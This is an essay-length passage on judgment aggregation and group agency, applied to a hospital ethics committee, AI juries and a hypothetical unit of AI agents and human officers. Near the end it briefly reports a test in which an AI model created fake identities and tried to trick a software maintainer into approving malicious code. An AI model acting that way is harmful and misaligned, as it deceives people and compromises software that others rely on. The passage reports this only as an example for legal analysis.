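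To see why one person ends up deciding everything, suppose any two members can settle any proposition. The committee must accept p because A and B do, and q because A and C do. It must then accept r, which only A accepts. By systematicity, A's support is therefore enough for every other proposition. In general, if two coalitions can each settle a proposition, so can the members they have in common. Repeating this step leads to a dictator, as in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

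This result requires a *minimally connected* agenda, meaning one that contains a minimal inconsistent set of at least three propositions and a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its members. The set {p, q, ¬r} meets both conditions, because negating p and q gives {¬p, ¬q, ¬r}, which is consistent.

The second theorem replaces systematicity with independence and *unanimity*, the requirement that the group accept whatever all its members accept. Again only dictatorships remain, but the agenda must also be *path-connected*, meaning that a chain of conditional entailments leads from any proposition to any other (leaving aside propositions that are true or false on logical grounds alone). One proposition conditionally entails another if it implies the other with the help of further propositions on the agenda that are compatible both with the first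 proposition and with the negation of the second. In the triage example, "sickest first is better than benefit first" implies "sickest first is better than a lottery" if we add "benefit first is better than a lottery". A coalition that can settle one proposition can then settle the next in the chain, and eventually all of them.

The committee's agenda isn't path-connected. Given ¬r, p implies ¬q, so a "yes" can lead to a "no", but no chain of implications leads from a "no" to a "yes". The committee could therefore use a rule that accepts p, q or r only if all three members accept it, and otherwise accepts the negation. This rule satisfies independence and unanimity, is always consistent and has no dictator. It fails systematicity because it favours "no". With the votes above, it rejects all three propositions, so the hospital would have to record that the patient hasn't validly consented,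 although two of the three members think she has.

A ranking of triage policies is a judgment set on propositions of the form "x is better than y", with the rule that betterness is transitive as the link between them. When there are at least three policies, this agenda is both minimally connected and path-connected. Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives becomes independence, and his Pareto principle becomes unanimity. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties is therefore a special case of the second theorem. (If ties are possible, only a slightly weaker version follows.)

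Researchers are still extending these results. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) treats agendas of propositions about what is necessary or possible. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a version for numerical judgments. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, number of workers and GDP. Each expert's GDP estimate is the product of the other two. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion.

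### Ways out, applied to the committee's votes

Each of the following procedures avoids the contradiction. A dash means that the committee makes no judgment.

| Procedure | p | q | r | What it costs here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes | overrules the majority on r |
| Conclusion-based | – | – | no | leaves the committee without reasons |
| Quota above two thirds | – | – | – | leaves everything undecided |
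| Fixed priority, with q last | yes | no | no | overrules the majority on q |
| Minimal total distance | tie | tie | tie | doesn't pick a unique result |

In the *premise-based procedure*, the committee votes on p and q and derives r from the results. The patient may then be treated, although B and C both think this would be wrong. The procedure gives up systematicity and requires the members to agree on which propositions are the premises.

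In the *conclusion-based procedure*, the committee votes only on r and doesn't allow the treatment. This gives up completeness. B's reason is that the patient didn't consent, and C's is that the treatment won't help her, so neither reason has a majority.

A *quota rule* accepts a proposition only if enough members do. Any quota above two thirds guarantees consistency on this agenda. If the group accepted three propositions that contradict each other, each supermajority would leave out less than a third of the members, so at least one member would have accepted all three and contradicted herself. But in a group of three, such a quota requires unanimity, and no proposition has unanimous support. The patient would probably go untreated, which amounts to a decision against treatment without anyone having to defend it.

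Quotas can cause a different problem in larger groups. If seven of ten members accept that the treatment offers a reasonable prospect of benefit, and seven accept that the patient has consented, as few as four may accept both claims. The group then accepts both claims but has no view on whether treating her is permissible. If the group also accepts whatever follows from these judgments, it approves a treatment that six members oppose.

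A committee with *fixed priority* takes the propositions in order and follows the majority on each, unless earlier judgments already settle it. If it takes p first and r second, it accepts p and rejects r, so it must reject q. If p comes last, it must reject p, and if r comes last, it must accept r. The committee always overrides the majority on the last proposition, so whoever sets the order has the same power as over the triage votes. List and Pettit point out that for many groups the order is simply the order of events. In their example, a political party promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, so by September those promises limit how it can vote on the rest of the budget.

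The *distance-based procedure* selects as a compromise the consistent judgment set with the smallest total distance from the members' sets, where the distance between two sets is the number of propositions on which they differ. A's set differs from B's on q and r and from C's on p and r, so its total is 4. B's and C's sets also total 4, while rejecting everything totals 5, so the three members' sets tie. Giving disagreements over p, q and r equal weight is itself a moral choice. If disagreement over r counts double, B's and C's sets tie for first place and the committee refuses the treatment. If it counts half, A's set wins and the committee approves the treatment.

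Other solutions change who decides or what the members think, rather than how their votes are counted. The committee could let its chair decide whenever the votes conflict, as company directors often do in effect. Or the members could talk until their views fit a pattern that makes majority judgments consistent. One such pattern exists when an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. A, B and C cannot form such a line. If discussion persuaded C to reject the consent too, they could stand in the order A, B, C, and B's judgments would prevail. But discussion may not have this effect, and it sometimes increases disagreement.

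The members could also report probabilities instead of answering yes or no. Suppose A gives both p and q a probability of 0.9, B gives p 0.9 and q 0.2, and C gives p 0.2 and q 0.9. Each member thinks p and q are independent, so their probabilities for r are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.18. The averages are 0.67 for p, 0.67 for q and 0.39 for r, which are coherent, so averaging avoids the contradiction. However, if p and q were independent, the probability of r would be 0.44 rather than 0.39. The averages therefore imply that benefit and consent are negatively related, although no member thinks they are. The group also has to decide whether a probability of 0.39 is enough to treat the patient.

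### How a member can misreport a premise

Under the premise-based procedure, B has a reason to lie. He thinks the treatment would benefit the patient but that giving it would be wrong. If he reports that it would not benefit her, p has only A's support. The committee then rejects p and therefore r, as B wanted. C could get the same result by pretending to doubt the consent.

The lie also leaves a false reason on the record. If the patient returns a month later with a clear and settled wish to be treated, the committee's official view will be that the treatment offers no reasonable prospect of benefit, even though only C really believed that.

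The same lie works under the distance-based procedure. If B rejects all three propositions, C's judgment set has the lowest total distance, 3, so the tie disappears and the committee refuses. Under the conclusion-based procedure, B gains nothing by lying, because his sincere vote against r already does all he can to bring about a refusal.

Dietrich and List show in their 2026 paper that this is a general trade-off. They count a proposition as manipulable if a member can move the group's judgment on it towards his own by misreporting his judgments. A rule that accepts all combinations of judgments can prevent this only if it satisfies independence and a monotonicity condition, which requires that the group's judgment doesn't change when another member comes to agree with it. On any agenda with the kind of three-way link that the committee faces, no rule can prevent manipulation while also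 being always consistent, treating members alike and staying neutral between any two judgment sets that divide the group. The rule that requires unanimity for every "yes" prevents manipulation, but it isn't neutral.

Members might not take such an opportunity. They would need to know roughly how their colleagues were going to vote and to care more about the verdict than about telling the truth. An ethics committee that discusses its reasons openly shows them how their colleagues are likely to vote, but it also forces B to defend a medical opinion he doesn't hold in front of people who can question it.

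### Does the committee owe the patient consistent reasons?

An individual physician who said that both conditions were met but refused to treat the patient would seem confused or dishonest. It is natural to expect a committee to be at least as consistent. The patient is entitled to an explanation, and a useful one tells her what would have to change. If the problem is consent, she can talk to the staff again, and if it is the prognosis, she can ask for another opinion. The committee also needs reasons so that it can decide the next patient's case in a similar way. List and Pettit argue that groups often want general principles because they have to answer to their own members or to outsiders. Philosophers who regard some groups as moral agents emphasize this demand.

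It doesn't follow that the committee must use the premise-based procedure. It could truthfully say that most members thought at least one condition was not met, though they disagreed about which. This explanation is consistent and follows from ¬r. It is less useful to the patient, but being treated based on A's opinion alone might be worse for her. If she hasn't consented, the hospital would violate her rights by treating her, and it would be hard to say who was responsible.

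The premise-based procedure looks worse still if the members also disagree about s, the proposition that benefit and consent are enough to make a treatment permissible. Suppose A accepts p and q but rejects s, because she thinks the committee must also consider how much the patient will suffer. B accepts p and s but thinks there was no consent. C accepts q and s but thinks there is no benefit. All three reject r. But p, q and s each have two votes out of three, so the procedure approves a treatment that every member thinks is wrong. List and Pettit give an example with the same pattern, in which employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device.

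Someone who believes there are correct answers can defend the premise-based procedure by its accuracy. Suppose a group has three members, each of whom is right about p 60% of the time and right about q 60% of the time, with all these judgments independent. If both conditions are met, the premise-based procedure correctly approves the treatment 42% of the time, compared with 30% for a vote on r. If only one condition is met, it correctly refuses 77% of the time, compared with 85% for a vote on r. It approves more permissible treatments but also more impermissible ones. With 101 members, the premise-based procedure approves a permissible treatment about 96% of the time, while a vote on r almost never approves it, because each member accepts both premises only 36% of the time. This advantage for large groups depends on the same assumptions of independence and competence as Condorcet's theorem,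 and those assumptions are doubtful for moral questions.

It can also be unclear which propositions are the premises, since "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise", as List and Pettit put it. In court, the law requires the judges to consider the contract before liability. Moral reasoning often runs in the other direction. C might be more certain that treating this patient would be wrong than of any general account of consent, and so conclude that a signature given in those circumstances can't be valid. Many philosophers test moral principles against judgments about particular cases in this way.

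If p and q are the reasons for r, it is odd to settle r without looking at them, and Dietrich and List accept that independence can be challenged for this reason. But independence also lets people who disagree deeply about theory act on a verdict they share. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both oppose the treatment without agreeing why. The committee could reasonably use different procedures for different purposes. For a treatment that can't be undone, it seems safer to require majorities for both premises and for r, and to accept that the committee will sometimes refuse without a common reason. When the committee writes a policy for future cases, the reasons matter more, because staff will have to apply them to patients the committee has never discussed.

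### Judgment aggregation with AI models

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, applied a procedure very close to the premise-based one to moral arguments on a Reddit forum. People there describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and commenters give a verdict with reasons. After 18 hours, the most upvoted comment's verdict becomes the forum's official one. The researchers selected 600 posts on which commenters were sharply divided.

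A language model, GPT-5.1, read each comment and recorded four yes-or-no judgments about the person who wrote the post: whether they caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologised. It also rated the quality of the comment's reasoning on five scales from 1 to 5, and these ratings determined the comment's weight. For harm and intent, the weight was

(justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

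For empathy and apology, the ratings for ethical principle and fairness replaced the two in brackets. A program called a constraint solver then found the set of answers that conflicted least with the weighted comments, and a decision tree turned these answers into a verdict. If there was no unjustified harm, the person was not at fault. If the harm was intentional, they were at fault. If it was accidental and the person had shown empathy or apologised, nobody was at fault. Otherwise, everyone was at fault.

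Because no constraint linked the four questions, the solver only had to take a weighted majority vote on each one separately to minimise conflict. The decision tree did the rest, and it contains most of the moral theory, such as the rule that no apology can excuse intentional harm. The four questions leave out consent, as Munir and colleagues acknowledge, so the system couldn't represent the hospital committee's disagreement.

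The system changed the official verdict in 372 of the 600 cases, or 62%, most often from "not at fault" to "at fault". The official verdict came from one popular comment, not from a majority of commenters, so this figure doesn't measure how often premises and conclusions conflict. The weights also changed the result. A comment with top ratings counted 25 times as much as one with the lowest, so the procedure didn't satisfy anonymity, and a language model's ratings determined how much each opinion counted. Every answer had to be yes or no, so even a comment that didn't mention an apology counted for or against one.

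Human reviewers agreed with the model's reading of 400 comments 81% of the time. Reviewers who hadn't seen the verdicts agreed with the system on 86% of 50 posts, but each post had only one review, and the reviewers were few and fairly similar to one another. The evidence suggests that the system's stricter verdicts are at least recognisable to other people, but it doesn't show that they are fairer.

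Anyone using a panel of AI models must also decide what exactly the panel votes on. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models looked for defects in another model's reasoning. On panels of different models, majority voting gave the fewest false alarms but caught only 38–63% of the defects. The same panels gave different results when one juror's objection was enough or when the jurors deliberated. The choice of method matters for linked judgments because a chain of reasoning is sound only if every step is. If each juror finds a different faulty step, a majority can approve every step even though every juror rejects the whole chain.

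Adding more models may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges were so similar that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A large panel with such similar errors would get little of the accuracy expected from the premise-based procedure.

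## The case for treating the group as a moral agent

Under the premise-based procedure, the ethics committee approves a treatment that two of its three members think is wrong. If the patient asks whose judgment this was, naming B or C would be false, and naming A would be misleading because A had only one of the three votes. The obvious answer is that the judgment was the committee's. Defenders of group agency take that answer literally. They think some organised groups have beliefs and goals of their own, and that such a group is a moral agent if it can also judge what is right and act accordingly.

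### What makes a group an agent

List and Pettit gave an influential defence of this view in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are, goals or desires about how things should be, and a capacity to act on the two together. It doesn't need a brain. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) counts a robot that stands fallen bottles upright on a table as an agent, because it adjusts its movements to the size, shape and position of each bottle. He doesn't count a sunflower that turns with the sun, because it copes with so little variation.

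People who act together don't automatically form a group agent. In another of Pettit's examples, strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share a goal and a plan, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. But a hospital has procedures for dealing with unforeseen events, and it keeps them when its staff change.

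In 1979, the philosopher Peter French called such procedures a *corporate internal decision structure*. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes this structure as an organisational chart and a set of rules for making corporate decisions. Together they combine the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision. When three people raise their hands in a meeting, their votes can then also count as the hospital approving a treatment. French's account explains how we can attribute an act to a corporation, but it leaves open whether the corporation's judgments could differ from those of its members.

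### List and Pettit's argument

List and Pettit argue that they could, roughly as follows:

1. A group that pursues goals over time needs judgments that fit together. A committee that thinks both conditions for treatment are met, and also that treatment is impermissible, can't guide the ward staff.
2. Majority voting on each issue can't guarantee such judgments, because of the discursive dilemma, and List and Pettit's theorem rules out many other voting rules too.
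3. The group therefore needs a procedure that will sometimes give it a judgment most of its members reject.
4. So nobody can work out the group's attitudes by looking at the members' attitudes one issue at a time.
5. To explain what the group does, we have to attribute attitudes to the group itself.

The last step needs more support than the others. List (2021) defends it in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* by looking at how social scientists explain behaviour. Economists model firms as agents that maximise profit, and scholars of international relations model states as strategic players. If these explanations work only by referring to the group's goals and beliefs, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think that those goals and beliefs are real. Physicists accept electromagnetic fields for the same kind of reason. The argument doesn't apply to pedestrians who happen to be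 on the same street, since treating them as one agent explains nothing.

### How a group's attitudes depend on its members

Group agents need no mysterious ingredient beyond their members and the way they are organised. List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes *supervene* on those of its members, which means that, with the procedure fixed, the group's attitudes can't change unless some member's attitudes do. It might seem to follow that the committee's view of r depends only on what the members think about r. But consider two cases under the premise-based procedure, where p is benefit, q is consent and r is permissibility:

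| | p, q, r in case 1 | p, q, r in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| B | yes, no, no | no, no, no |
| C | no, yes, no | no, yes, no |
| Committee | yes, yes, yes | no, yes, no |

The only difference is that B has changed his mind about the benefit. This changes the committee's view of r, even though no member's view of r has changed. The members' complete judgment sets therefore determine the committee's view of r, but their views of r alone don't.

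In extreme cases, the group can accept something that none of its members believes. When the three members also voted on whether benefit and consent were enough to make a treatment permissible, the procedure approved a treatment that all three opposed.

### Real agents or useful fictions?

A group can avoid step 3 by making fewer judgments. If the committee votes only on r, it never overrules a majority of its members, but it then has no view about benefit or consent. Even Moen, a critic of group agency, says in *Redundant Group Agency* that such a group fails to form beliefs we would expect an agent to have. The theorem shows only that contradictions are possible, and a committee of like-minded people might go years without one, but it still needs a procedure for when one occurs.

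Most of the dispute concerns step 5. In *Group Agents Are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit considers three ways of denying that group agents are real. The first is that "the company wants to expand" is just shorthand for what certain people in the company want. The second goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a group speaks only through an authorised person or a majority, and is an agent "by fiction". The third is that scholars model groups as agents because it helps them make predictions, without believing that they really are agents.

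Pettit argues against Hobbes that a majority may not have a consistent voice for the group to adopt. The shorthand view has a similar problem, because the group's attitudes may not match those of any individuals. Against the third view, Pettit relies on Daniel Dennett's account of agency, on which a system is an agent if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List is more cautious and treats successful prediction as good evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent.

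Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts that majorities can contradict themselves but argues that individuals still control the outcome. If B sets the committee's agenda, he can get a refusal by putting only r to the vote, or an approval by putting the premises to the vote. Members can also vote strategically. If B and C care most about the verdict, they can misreport a premise to get a refusal. If each instead cares most about having his view of a premise accepted, they can let the treatment through even under the conclusion-based procedure. Moen concludes that the members' priorities, rather than the procedure, determine the result.

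This shows that a group's decision can often be explained in terms of individuals, but Moen reaches that explanation partly by working backwards. Whatever the committee decides, he infers that the agenda setter or the voters wanted that result. Yet three members who answered each question honestly would also approve the treatment, without any of them trying to bring that about. Moen would say that they could have voted differently and chose not to. Even so, the committee's procedure and past rulings would probably be a better guide to next year's decisions than the private motives of three people who might have left by then.

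Moen's second argument is harder to answer. Suppose that all three members believe the treatment would benefit the patient, but B and C want a refusal and so vote "no" on p. The committee then rejects something that every member believes. This would baffle anyone who treats the committee as a single agent, since it had the evidence. List and Pettit compare members to the group's eyes and ears, but members, unlike eyes and ears, can have a stake in the verdict. The best reply is probably that agency comes in degrees, and that a group whose members regularly deceive it is a poor agent. On this view, Moen's argument gives groups a reason to discuss their evidence openly but doesn't show that well-run groups aren't agents.

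It is also unclear how a group agent could come into existence. According to Pettit, people become one by undertaking to reason together, but Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, points out that it is hard to see how a collective could do this unless it were already an agent. Pettit's more recent work suggests a way out. He requires the group as a whole to pursue its goals flexibly, speak with a single voice, and be able to make and keep commitments, but individual members need only knowingly play their parts and accept that others play theirs. They can do so reluctantly, as when someone takes a job because the alternative is starvation. So people could perhaps start a group agent through separate individual acts, for example if each of them decides to go along with the same spokesperson.

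### Fitness to be held responsible

A chess program may be an agent in List's sense, but nobody holds it morally responsible for its moves. One reason to ask whether groups can bear blame is that blaming individuals sometimes doesn't seem to be enough. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy at every level, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Pettit and List think it would have been right to hold the company itself responsible.

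List adds that it would be a mistake to call something responsible merely because we need someone to blame. A hurricane can do enormous damage that is no human's fault, and it still isn't responsible. An entity must have the right capacities, and List, who adapts his conditions from *Group Agency*, requires three:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
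- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or reasonable access to that information.
- **Control:** it has the control required to choose between its options.

Most animals fail the first condition. Someone whose captors keep all relevant information from her may fail the second, and someone who acts under an irresistible compulsion fails the third.

An organisation can satisfy the first condition if it has ways of making moral judgments and acting on them. Pettit calls such a group *conversable*, because outsiders can challenge its actions with moral reasons and expect reasons in return. List mentions ethics committees as one mechanism that makes this possible. The hospital's ethics committee is therefore part of what could make the hospital a moral agent, and it may also be a small group agent itself. A hospital that ignored its committee's rulings would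 lose much of its claim to moral agency.

Whether an organisation satisfies the conditions depends on how it is set up, so List proposes that regulators let a powerful organisation operate in high-stakes settings only if it has structures that make it fit to be held responsible. Regulators could also require it to have enough money or insurance to pay compensation.

### The parallel with AI systems

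List's definition of agency doesn't specify what an agent is made of. Human agents run on biological hardware and robots on electronic hardware. He suggests that group agents run on social hardware, so we can think of them as AI systems made of people and procedures. If we accept that a company can be responsible, we can't rule out a responsible machine just because somebody built it.

A group agent is made up of people, whereas people usually only design and operate an AI system. A group's attitudes depend so closely on its members' attitudes that List needs the impossibility theorems to show that the group's aren't reducible to the members'. He needs no such theorem for an autonomous AI system, since nobody's attitudes fix the system's. Its designers influence it, but parents also influence their children, and we don't normally blame parents for what their adult children do.

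Treating a group as a moral agent doesn't excuse the people involved. List thinks humans can share responsibility for what groups and AI systems do if they carried out the act, authorised it or designed the system that produced it. But he thinks their combined responsibility may still be less than we would assign to one person who had done the same thing. He wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes on full responsibility for it, is fit to be held responsible. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by saying "the algorithm did it".

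List sees no obstacle in principle to moral reasoning by machines. Developers could program moral constraints explicitly, which makes it easier to check in advance that the system will obey them, but moral norms are very hard to write down. They could instead train the system on examples of moral decisions, which might capture human judgment better but makes the system's reliability harder to verify. List wrote in 2021 that existing systems were far from moral agency. Language models have since become able to discuss moral reasons at length, which looks like conversability, but the condition also requires the system to act on its judgments.

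List is more restrictive about rights and moral status. He distinguishes *derivative* rights, which we give an entity because doing so is useful to others, from *non-derivative* rights, which it has because it matters in itself. A university needs the right to own buildings and employ people, but only because of what it does for society. He thinks companies and AI systems could have derivative rights, but that an entity can have non-derivative rights only if it is at least potentially conscious, meaning that there is, or could be, something it is like to be that entity.

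List doubts that corporations or the AI systems of 2021 were conscious, because they lacked the highly integrated information processing found in mammalian brains. His doubt relies mainly on integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. He leaves open that future machines with brain-like structures might be conscious. His view has the odd consequence that if a hospital is a moral agent but isn't conscious, it can wrong its patients, but nobody can wrong it by closing it down.

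### A unit of AI agents and human officers

Suppose a hospital hands routine treatment approvals to a unit with three AI agents and two human officers. One agent judges whether the treatment offers a reasonable prospect of benefit, another judges whether the patient has consented, and the third derives and issues the verdict. A medical officer can stop any decision, and a compliance officer can change the rules.

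The unit plausibly meets List's definition of an agent. It keeps records of how things are, it has a goal, and it adjusts what it does when a new treatment or a new kind of patient arrives. Its members are harder to identify. Pettit thinks that human group agents need members who knowingly go along with the group, unlike bees, which serve the hive more or less mechanically. If the AI agents are like the bees, perhaps the unit has only two members, and the AI agents are sophisticated equipment. This matters little under List's functional definition, because the unit can have beliefs and goals either way.

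**Moral agency.** The unit refuses treatment whenever there is no consent, but it could do this without making moral judgments, just as a cash machine can be accurate without understanding honesty. Suppose a daughter complains that her mother was confused when she signed the form. If the complaint reaches the compliance officer, and her ruling changes both this decision and how the consent agent treats similar patients, the unit has responded to a moral reason. A critic could say that only the officer responded. List would answer that it doesn't matter which part of an organisation makes it responsive, as long as the organisation as a whole responds. That answer is plausible only if the officer's ruling changes what the unit does. If the daughter receives only a letter of apology, the unit fails the condition for moral agency.

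A group may satisfy the knowledge condition even though none of its members knew enough to judge the case. Suppose a nurse had written that the patient was confused, but the consent agent couldn't open the record containing her note, so no member of the unit had all the relevant information. If the hospital could have linked the two records in a morning, the unit had reasonable access to the note and can't plead ignorance. The unit can plead ignorance if the nurse never wrote the note and nobody had reason to ask her.

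**Control.** If the unit makes 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift, the medical officer has 72 seconds for each, so she may have little real power to stop them. But the unit itself still has control if its own procedures can lead to either answer and its officers can correct those procedures. It doesn't have control if the software supplier can alter the AI agents remotely without the officers knowing, or if the finance director decides in advance how many treatments the unit will approve. If the finance director decides, it would make more sense to hold the hospital responsible than the unit.

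### Do only individuals act?

Shortly after the Second World War, when people were debating whether the Germans as a people were responsible for its atrocities, the philosopher H. D. Lewis argued that only individuals act and answer for their actions. He thought respect for the dignity of the individual required this. But List's account doesn't imply that we should blame a whole people, which would be unfair to those who resisted. Not every population is an organised agent, and even when a group is responsible, a member shares the blame only if he carried out, authorised or designed what the group did.

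Lewis's concern is harder to answer in the case of punishment. If a court fines the hospital, the money comes out of the budget for patient care, and most of the patients had nothing to do with the decision. List's distinction between the group's responsibility and the members' doesn't prevent the fine from affecting those patients.

Manuel Velasquez raised what Fourie regards as the strongest sustained objection to French, arguing that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. In later work, he added that individuals have conscious minds in which beliefs and intentions literally exist, while we can only speak of groups *as if* they had them. List replies to the first point that causing a group's act isn't the same as performing it. For example, the clerk who enters an approval into the hospital's computer helps to cause the treatment, but the decision isn't hers. Velasquez's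 second point depends on whether beliefs and intentions require consciousness, and List's definition assumes that they don't. Someone who thinks they do will reject group agents and unconscious AI agents for the same reason.

### Guilt and blame

Some philosophers think that moral responsibility depends on emotions such as guilt, blame and indignation. On their view, these emotions help people reach a shared moral understanding and value one another as members of a moral community. This creates a problem for List and Pettit, whose procedures work on propositions. From "the treatment would help" and "the patient consented", a committee can infer that the treatment is permissible. But guilt and indignation are directed at agents, and no rule of inference leads from one agent to another. Even if every member felt guilty towards the patient, no aggregation rule would make the committee feel guilty.

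The committee could vote to accept the proposition "we wronged this patient", but that would give it a belief and not an emotion. Defenders of group agency can reply that a belief may be enough if the group acts on it. A hospital that admits it did wrong, compensates the patient and changes its consent policy has done most of what we want guilt to make people do. List's conditions don't mention emotion, and he says that fitness to be held responsible doesn't require consciousness.

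This reply works if emotions matter because of what they lead people to do, but not if feeling guilt is part of taking responsibility. Many patients who receive a well-drafted apology from a hospital's legal department may suspect that something is missing. The objection does not affect the rest of List and Pettit's theory, since a group without emotions could still have beliefs and goals.

### Autonomy and history

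Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that neither robots nor collectives can be morally responsible, because both lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. Even a robot with every capacity we could ask for would have got its values from its designers, and Hakli and Mäkelä think this history undermines its autonomy. They see a similar problem in collectives, which get their goals from their founders and members.

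The objection assumes *historicism*. As *Group Responsibility and Historicism* explains, historicists think that an agent's responsibility for an action partly depends on her past, whereas *structuralists* think it depends only on her psychological structure when she acts. If two people have the same cruel character, but one acquired it overnight from a brainwasher, a structuralist treats them alike, while a historicist may excuse the brainwashed one. List's three conditions concern what an entity can do, know and control, so they fit structuralism more easily.

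A defender of group agency can also accept historicism but question whether it excludes every group. An old hospital may have used its own procedures to rewrite its founding charter many times in response to criticism. If so, its present values are partly its own work, much as an adult's are. This reply is less convincing for the unit with AI agents if the supplier chose the agents' goals last month and the unit cannot revise them.

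Both camps accept that someone can be indirectly responsible because of an earlier choice, as a driver can be if he freely decided to get drunk. So even if the new unit isn't autonomous, the hospital may be responsible for putting it in charge.

### Legal agency without moral agency

Philosophers haven't settled whether a group like this can be a moral agent. In 2026 Fourie sorted agency into eight kinds, by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. He calls the legal agency of corporations conventional, but the moral agency of non-human collectives contested, and List disagrees with Hakli and Mäkelä about it. He says it is controversial whether an individual AI system could be a moral agent, and thinks it unlikely that any existing AI technology is one. On his definitions, a collective is human only if it consists of human individuals, so the unit of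 AI agents and officers would be a non-human collective, and its moral agency would be contested.

Fourie thinks legal agency deserves separate attention because an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it doesn't meet the demanding conditions for moral agency. He cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. He argues that when a system pursues its goal by means nobody asked for, it may be hard to attribute its actions to any particular person.

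The law already treats a company's liability as a separate question from whether it can feel guilt or is the author of its own values. For example, a patient can sue a hospital for treating her without her consent, and the court doesn't have to settle that second question.

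## The case for modelling institutions as rules about rules

Two hospitals could have ethics committees whose members hold the same opinions about a patient and vote the same way. If a committee's refusal stops the treatment in the first hospital, but the attending physician may ignore it in the second, the patient is much safer from unwanted treatment in the first. A tally of the members' judgments would be the same for both hospitals. The tally also leaves out who appointed the members, whether the patient can appeal, and what the hospital may order its staff to do.

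People who model institutions as layered rules think that much of an institution's ethics lies in arrangements like these, but they don't have to reject group agency. An organisation can look like one actor from outside and like an arrangement of roles from inside, as Boer and Sileno (2018) put it in *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI*. French's corporate decision structure is an arrangement of this kind, but someone can study the arrangement without deciding whether the hospital has beliefs.

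Boer and Sileno also justify having rules at all by citing the economist Ronald Heiner, who argued in 1983 that when a problem far exceeds an agent's competence, the agent usually does better over time by following simple rules than by looking for the best option in each case. A night nurse who follows a rule to check every consent form relies partly on moral thinking already done by whoever wrote the rule. She will waste some time, but she will probably make fewer serious mistakes than a nurse who decides for each patient whether consent matters.

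### Rules that define and rules that require

The philosopher John Searle distinguished two kinds of rule. A *regulative rule* governs something people could do anyway, as "drive on the right" governs driving. A *constitutive rule* makes an activity or status possible. For example, nobody could win at chess without the rules of chess. Searle gave constitutive rules the form "A counts as B in context C".

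These rules can form chains. In a hospital, a mark on a form might count as a signature, and a signature might count as consent if the patient is an adult and knows the risks. So when the committee members dispute whether consent is an inner choice or an act of communication, they are partly disputing which constitutive rule the hospital should have.

King, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking*, stress that constitutive rules differ from causal ones. Rain makes grass wet, but a sprinkler does too, so dry weather doesn't prove the grass is dry. By contrast, if a hospital recognises only a signature or a spoken "yes" before a witness as consent, a nod doesn't count there, even if the patient meant it.

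An institution can also restrict who has the power to produce an effect. At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid only if the auctioneer has registered the bidder. Similarly, a visiting surgeon can't vote by raising her hand at the committee's meeting.

### Ostrom's three levels

Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, sorted rules by the kind of decision they govern:

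- *Operational rules* govern everyday actions, such as checking the consent form before giving a drug.
- *Collective-choice rules* determine who may change the operational rules and how. The committee might be able to amend the consent policy by majority vote.
- *Constitutional rules* determine who may change the collective-choice rules and how. The hospital board might need a two-thirds majority to alter the committee's membership or voting procedure.

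The same person can act at several levels. A nurse might follow the consent policy on Monday and help to amend it on Tuesday.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that manage buildings. Its proposed constitution is a set of higher-order rules that bind every agent, whoever built it, and govern how people or agents change lower rules such as energy tariffs. Mechanisms separate from the agents enforce the constitution, which is *entrenched*, meaning that amending it requires a more demanding procedure than changing an ordinary rule. Designers have to decide which rules belong at each level and how hard each should be to amend. Entrenching too much is also a mistake. If changing a drug's maximum dose requires a two-thirds vote of the hospital board, the limit may stay in place after the evidence no longer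 supports it.

Ostrom's levels concern how people make rules, but there can also be limits on what the rules may require. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) describes rule-makers as strongly bound by the procedures for enacting rules and only loosely by limits on their content. If the hospital board votes on a new consent policy without a quorum, the policy doesn't change. If the board has a quorum but the new policy violates patients' rights, the policy is in force, though a court may annul it or fine the hospital.

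### How a higher institution checks a lower one

In *Governing Government*, King (2015) outlined a framework for limiting the content of institutions' rules. A first-tier institution governs people or software agents through *first-order norms*, which require or forbid their actions. A second-tier institution governs the first through *second-order norms*, which require or forbid first-order norms. The pattern can continue upwards with higher-order norms.

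King intended the framework partly for apps that collect environmental data from people's phones. A user could set up her own small institution to govern the contracts apps offered her, and the software would reject or revise any contract that violated the rights she wanted to keep.

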